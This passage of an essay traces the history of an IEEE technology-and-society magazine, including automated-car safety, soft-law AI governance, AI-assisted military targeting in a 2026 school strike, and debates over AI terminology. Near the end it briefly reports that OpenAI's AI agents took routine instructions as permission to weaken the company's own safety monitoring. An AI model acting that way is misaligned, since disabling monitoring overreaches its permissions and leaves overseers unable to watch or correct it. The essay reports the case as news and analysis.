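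They concluded that highly automated cars should stay off public roads until each company had shown, in carefully monitored trials on test tracks, that its cars would not make the roads less safe. The trials should include human drivers and cars from competing brands. They argued that drug companies have to prove a drug is safe before selling it, and that automated cars might affect more people than any single drug.

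This demand is reasonable but has a practical weakness. American drivers kill someone a little more than once every 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show directly that its cars kill fewer people. That is not possible on a test track. A track can expose gross failures, and the demand was only for evidence that safety would not get worse. But drug trials move from the laboratory to human volunteers in stages, which is closer to what the car companies ended up doing on public roads.

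In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee at the wheel was not watching the road. Borenstein and his co-authors had described this problem of inattention. Loyola University Chicago quotes an operator who complained that Uber was asking people to do a robot's job, driving loops without getting tired. The rule against deception also proved relevant. After one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash.

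Waymo's record is the best evidence against keeping the cars off the roads. Its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so there is no driver to become inattentive. According to Waymo's own published analyses, they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They did this while sharing ordinary roads with human drivers, which the 2017 article had predicted would make the cars much harder to design and test. A ban until the track trials were complete would have delayed these benefits and might have led to more deaths than it prevented.

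Borenstein, Herkert and Miller made a stronger case about whole systems, which they developed in a follow-up paper, *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics* (2017). A car that is very good at avoiding crashes can still hold up the emergency services. In San Francisco, driverless cars repeatedly got in their way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into the scene of a fire.

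It is much harder to tell whether the designers behaved as the article asked. Companies publish miles driven and crashes, but outsiders rarely learn whether an engineer objected to a design and how the managers responded. The public knows these details about BART because three engineers spoke up and lost their jobs.

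## AI becomes the main subject, 2018 to 2026

Jeremy Pitt, a professor at Imperial College London, became editor in January 2018, after serving as an associate editor and guest-editing several special issues. According to IEEE SSIT, he studies how groups of software agents can organize themselves, such as how devices in a sensor network can share a limited resource fairly without using it up. His engineering already involved a political question, because anyone who writes rules for such a group has to decide what counts as a fair share.

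On his appointment, Pitt repeated the old saying that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, "if only because design is never neutral". Balabanian had argued much the same in 1980. Pitt added that scientists and technologists could no longer distance themselves from the legal, social and political consequences of their inventions.

Like earlier editors, Pitt relied on guest editors for special issues, and SSIT's annual symposium supplied some of the themes. The September 2022 issue, on technological stewardship and responsible innovation, took its theme from the 2021 symposium. Ketra Schmitt of Concordia University in Montreal co-edited that issue and succeeded Pitt in January 2024, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023) announced.

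### A second journal

SSIT also started a research journal in these years, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. John Impagliazzo, the society's vice president for publications, had wanted one since 2014. Other board members agreed that SSIT was falling short of its mission without a place to publish in-depth research. In 2016 SSIT asked Katina Michael, who was still editing the magazine, to lead work on a proposal. The proposal had to pass five stages of IEEE approval, followed by a market survey in 2018. The first issue appeared in March 2020, with Michael as editor-in-chief.

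According to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*, the main difference between the magazine and the *Transactions* is that every *Transactions* article must apply or extend some theory. Articles in the journal are also expected to have a sound method and primary evidence, and advocacy is accepted only if evidence supports it. The magazine has no such rule, so it can print opinions and complaints from engineers or lawyers.

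The *Transactions* published 112 items in its first four years, including editorials, and IEEE indexed 36 of them under the term "AI". Its page budget rose from 192 in 2020 to 352 in 2023. Roba Abbas of the University of Wollongong joined Michael as co-editor-in-chief in 2023. George Roussos and Jordan Richard Schoenherr took over in January 2026, as the magazine reported in *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025).

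SSIT intended the new journal to become its flagship technical publication, but still called the magazine its flagship in July 2023. The two probably compete for some of the same authors, which matters because the magazine published fewer than 30 refereed papers a year under Michael.

### Soft law and unequal power

The magazine's December 2021 issue was about governing AI by soft law, meaning rules that set expectations for how organizations behave but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, ethical guidelines, technical standards and certification schemes. IEEE writes soft law itself, and one article in the issue, *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations for people who build autonomous systems.

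The main arguments for soft law are its speed and reach. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and the technology may have changed by then. A professional body can write guidelines in months, apply them across borders and revise them if they work badly. Several bodies can also try different rules at once, which helps when nobody yet knows which rules are right.

The weakness is that nobody has to comply. The same article cites an inventory by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, which by April 2020 had collected more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. A company can also write its own guidelines and judge its own compliance. The historian G. Pascal Zachary later complained in the magazine that Google had committed to "responsible development" of AI without stating who defines responsibility.

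Most of the remedies rely on other institutions to help enforce soft law. A government can buy only from suppliers that follow a standard, an insurer can charge more to those that don't, and a consumer protection agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. These measures also make soft law slower, because companies will lobby over a standard that decides who wins contracts. Another remedy is to involve the public in writing the rules, so that people have more reason to trust them. The article's sources include the OECD's work on citizen participation and a UNESCO public consultation on the ethics of AI.

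Another case among the article's sources suggests that public involvement has limits too. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers proposed, lowering nearly 40 percent of them. Students protested, and within days the government abandoned the results, which Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed on a "mutant algorithm". The regulator had consulted the public that spring, but most families learned how the method affected them only when the grades arrived.

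Soft law works best when the people affected can bargain with the organizations that write it. In June 2022 the magazine published an argument that compared the result of unequal power to "modern indentured servitude". Indentured servants in colonial America usually agreed to work for several years to pay for their passage, but they could not then leave, and a master could sell their contract to someone else.

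The comparison is useful for thinking about consent. People accept a platform's terms with a click, often because their employer, school or friends already use it, and the platform can later change those terms. The comparison best fits drivers and couriers who find all their work through one app and can't take their ratings to another. It fits ordinary users less well, since no court will force anyone back onto a social network. Their problem is closer to a monopoly, which governments already have laws against.

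### Schmitt and generative AI

Clinton Andrews asked in his president's column of March 2022 whether the study of technology and society had become just another academic specialty.

There is some evidence that engineers in industry had become less involved. In the 1970s, the committee's leaders included some, such as Kotasek at Sperry Rand. In two articles in 2024, the magazine introduced eleven associate editors serving under Schmitt. Nine worked at universities or had retired from one. The other two were Neha Chugh, a lawyer with her own practice, and Antonio Bucchiarone, a researcher at an Italian foundation. None worked as an engineer in a company.

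The academics come from a wide range of fields. They include Safiya Noble, who is known for her work on discrimination by search engines, and Peter Lewis, who works on trustworthy AI with the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. Stephen Cranefield, a computer scientist in New Zealand, said in *Introducing the Editorial Board* (2024) that working for the magazine had made him more critical of claims that a technology will inevitably benefit society. This is direct testimony that the magazine changed a technical researcher's thinking, though it comes from one of its editors.

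Schmitt worked as a health inspector and a statistical analyst before graduate school, and later led a team at the Battelle Memorial Institute that modeled the economic impact of terrorism. At Concordia she uses computer models to study policy questions where both the science and the social effects are uncertain. Her first term, which is renewable, runs to the end of 2026.

In 2023 and 2024, the magazine devoted issues to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The first of the two articles on the editorial board, which the magazine published in March 2024, acknowledged that AI filled much of that issue and of other recent ones. But it argued that the underlying problems were old, with similar concerns dating back to the origins of automation. It also set a goal of reaching more engineers.

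The September 2025 issue covered teaching with generative AI. The subject matters especially in engineering, where graduates have to check work that other people's safety depends on. Bowyer's 2002 teaching module on missile defense relied on students having written enough programs to know how hard testing is. Students who leave the programming to an AI system get less of that experience, although they may get more practice at finding mistakes in code they did not write.

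Two articles in the March 2026 issue were about children. One discussed whether adults would help children question AI output, and in the other Jun Zhao argued for designing AI that respects children's agency. The talking doll in the magazine's 2016 toys issue played its replies from a stock of recordings, so its makers could read every possible reply, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

The issue's cover story dealt with heat and lost sleep among homeless people in the United States, whose number passed 770,000 in the 2024 count, and had little to do with AI (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026). An article the magazine posted in July 2026 was skeptical of digital tools in general. It proposed a "Binder Test" for home care technology, under which the paper binder that carers already share is the more ethical choice until a digital system is as accessible and reliable.

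### Does technology drive history?

Zachary's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), also published in March, discussed technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Most scholars of the subject think instead that social choices shape technologies. Zachary asked why public figures continue to ignore this scholarship.

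Zachary's main example was Bernie Sanders, the left-wing American senator, who released a video lecture in October 2025 called "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders warned that automation might destroy 100 million jobs in ten years. Zachary thought Sanders described AI as a force from outside society, and asked whether the senator was a victim of "false consciousness", Engels's term for acting without knowing one's real motives. In Zachary's view, people who think this way can only propose "guardrails" around AI and don't ask who should design AI itself.

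The charge of determinism against Sanders is too strong. He called for a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for everyone, all of which would change who gains from AI. A thorough determinist would have less reason to propose them. But none of these measures affects which AI systems companies build, and Zachary is right about that.

Zachary also compared warnings about AI with the letter that Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in August 1939 about a possible atomic bomb. He argued that effective warnings describe an urgent threat that crosses borders and come from people with special knowledge, often those building the technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fits this description. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Zachary worried that such a warning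 can start a race to build the thing it warns about.

Roosevelt first responded to Einstein's letter by setting up a small committee with $6,000 for research. The huge American bomb program came only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. With AI, the technical evidence is already public, and the companies issuing the warnings are also competing to build it.

Zachary ended by asking scholars to take determinism more seriously. He cited Langdon Winner, a political theorist who complained about 25 years ago that his colleagues' theories were good at explaining past choices but nearly useless for present ones. Zachary suggested using determinism as a thought experiment to see how far technical systems limit people's choices. In the issue's editorial, Pamela Tudge and Schmitt pointed to the vast capital that AI firms have drawn from other technology companies. Much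 of AI's apparent momentum comes from that money, which investors could have spent differently.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, next to a Revolutionary Guard base in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Iran put the toll at 168 or more, according to *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026).

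*Automated Warfare and Civilian Harm*, an essay on the strike that the magazine published in September, warned that errors from outdated information, flawed databases or automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence) can spread quickly through a military chain of command. For example, if a database wrongly lists a building as military, software that ranks targets can pass the mistake on in seconds, and the officer who approves a strike may see only a firm recommendation. This danger comes from software that advises people, unlike the subject of the magazine's 2017 issue on military robots, which was machines in the field.

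Less is certain about what AI did at Minab itself:

- The United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials who described an unfinished investigation to the *New York Times*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites the report.
- Senior officials said that the Pentagon used an AI-powered system called Maven during the campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. This describes the campaign as a whole and does not show that Maven selected the school.
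- Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.
- Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

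The essay describes a real danger, but nobody has yet shown publicly that it explains this strike. An old record could have led to the same attack without AI.

The essay's remedy was "war juries". Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and no jury could examine that many beforehand. A jury that met afterwards could examine a few cases closely, but it would need the records that the Pentagon has withheld. Without the power to demand them, it would get no further than Unger did with BART's managers in 1973.

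Others have looked to existing institutions. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for legislators to ask defense officials about AI in targeting. Congress can at least compel witnesses to appear. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike broke the laws of war. A UN fact-finding body concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, although Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the body could have made a more convincing case.

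### An argument about words

In June 2026 the magazine published *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI*, a commentary by Colin Ashruf, an independent advisor with a doctorate from Delft University of Technology. Ashruf argued that words such as "intelligent", "autonomous" and "generative" make people mistake a tool for something like a person. He wrote that AI systems are "trained" only in the sense that a car's engine control unit is when a garage recalibrates it. In his view, they blend existing examples and create nothing, much as a brush on a spinning wheel flings paint at a canvas. He suggested calling AI an "adaptive statistical pattern engine".

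Some of Ashruf's arguments hold up well. When a chatbot invents a scholarly paper, people call it a hallucination, which implies a temporary malfunction. Ashruf pointed out that the same process produces true and false answers, so users should check both. He also thought that talk of thinking machines distracts from inequality, which he considered the more pressing danger.

His claim that AI cannot create was wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The models had no existing proof to imitate, and the result also exists in a form that a computer can check line by line. Random output, like paint flung from a wheel, would not pass such a check. The proof doesn't show whether the models understood what they were doing.

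Ashruf also overestimated how well developers understand their systems. "They know exactly what the algorithm does and how it does it," he wrote. Developers know the training procedure, but it sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so the comparison with an engine control unit fails. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that month, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

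Ashruf has good reason to object to the word "autonomous" if it means having a will of one's own. But engineers generally use it for a machine that operates without continuous human control, and today's agents, which can work alone for hours, meet that definition. A manager would learn less about how closely to watch an agent from his preferred phrase, "degrees of freedom".

A reader replied in October, in a letter subtitled "Not Always Negative". The reader argued that if people stop discussing superintelligence and it then arrives, ethical and policy preparations will be inadequate and the public will panic more. The point about preparation is convincing, because governments prepare for floods and epidemics without being sure when they will come, and AI has advanced too quickly for anyone to rule out systems far more capable than people. The claim about panic is weaker, since constant talk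 of superintelligence can alarm people too. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that public debate swings between panic over rogue machines and utopian hype.

Ashruf objected mainly to language that makes today's systems sound human, while the letter writer defended discussing systems that may come later. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because people can plan for superintelligence without using the word for today's chatbots.

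The American government has made that harder. According to *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (Tewari, 2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". John McCarthy had introduced the older term in 1955, partly to set his new field apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. An agency that already calls its software "super intelligence" will need another name for what the letter writer wants it to prepare for.
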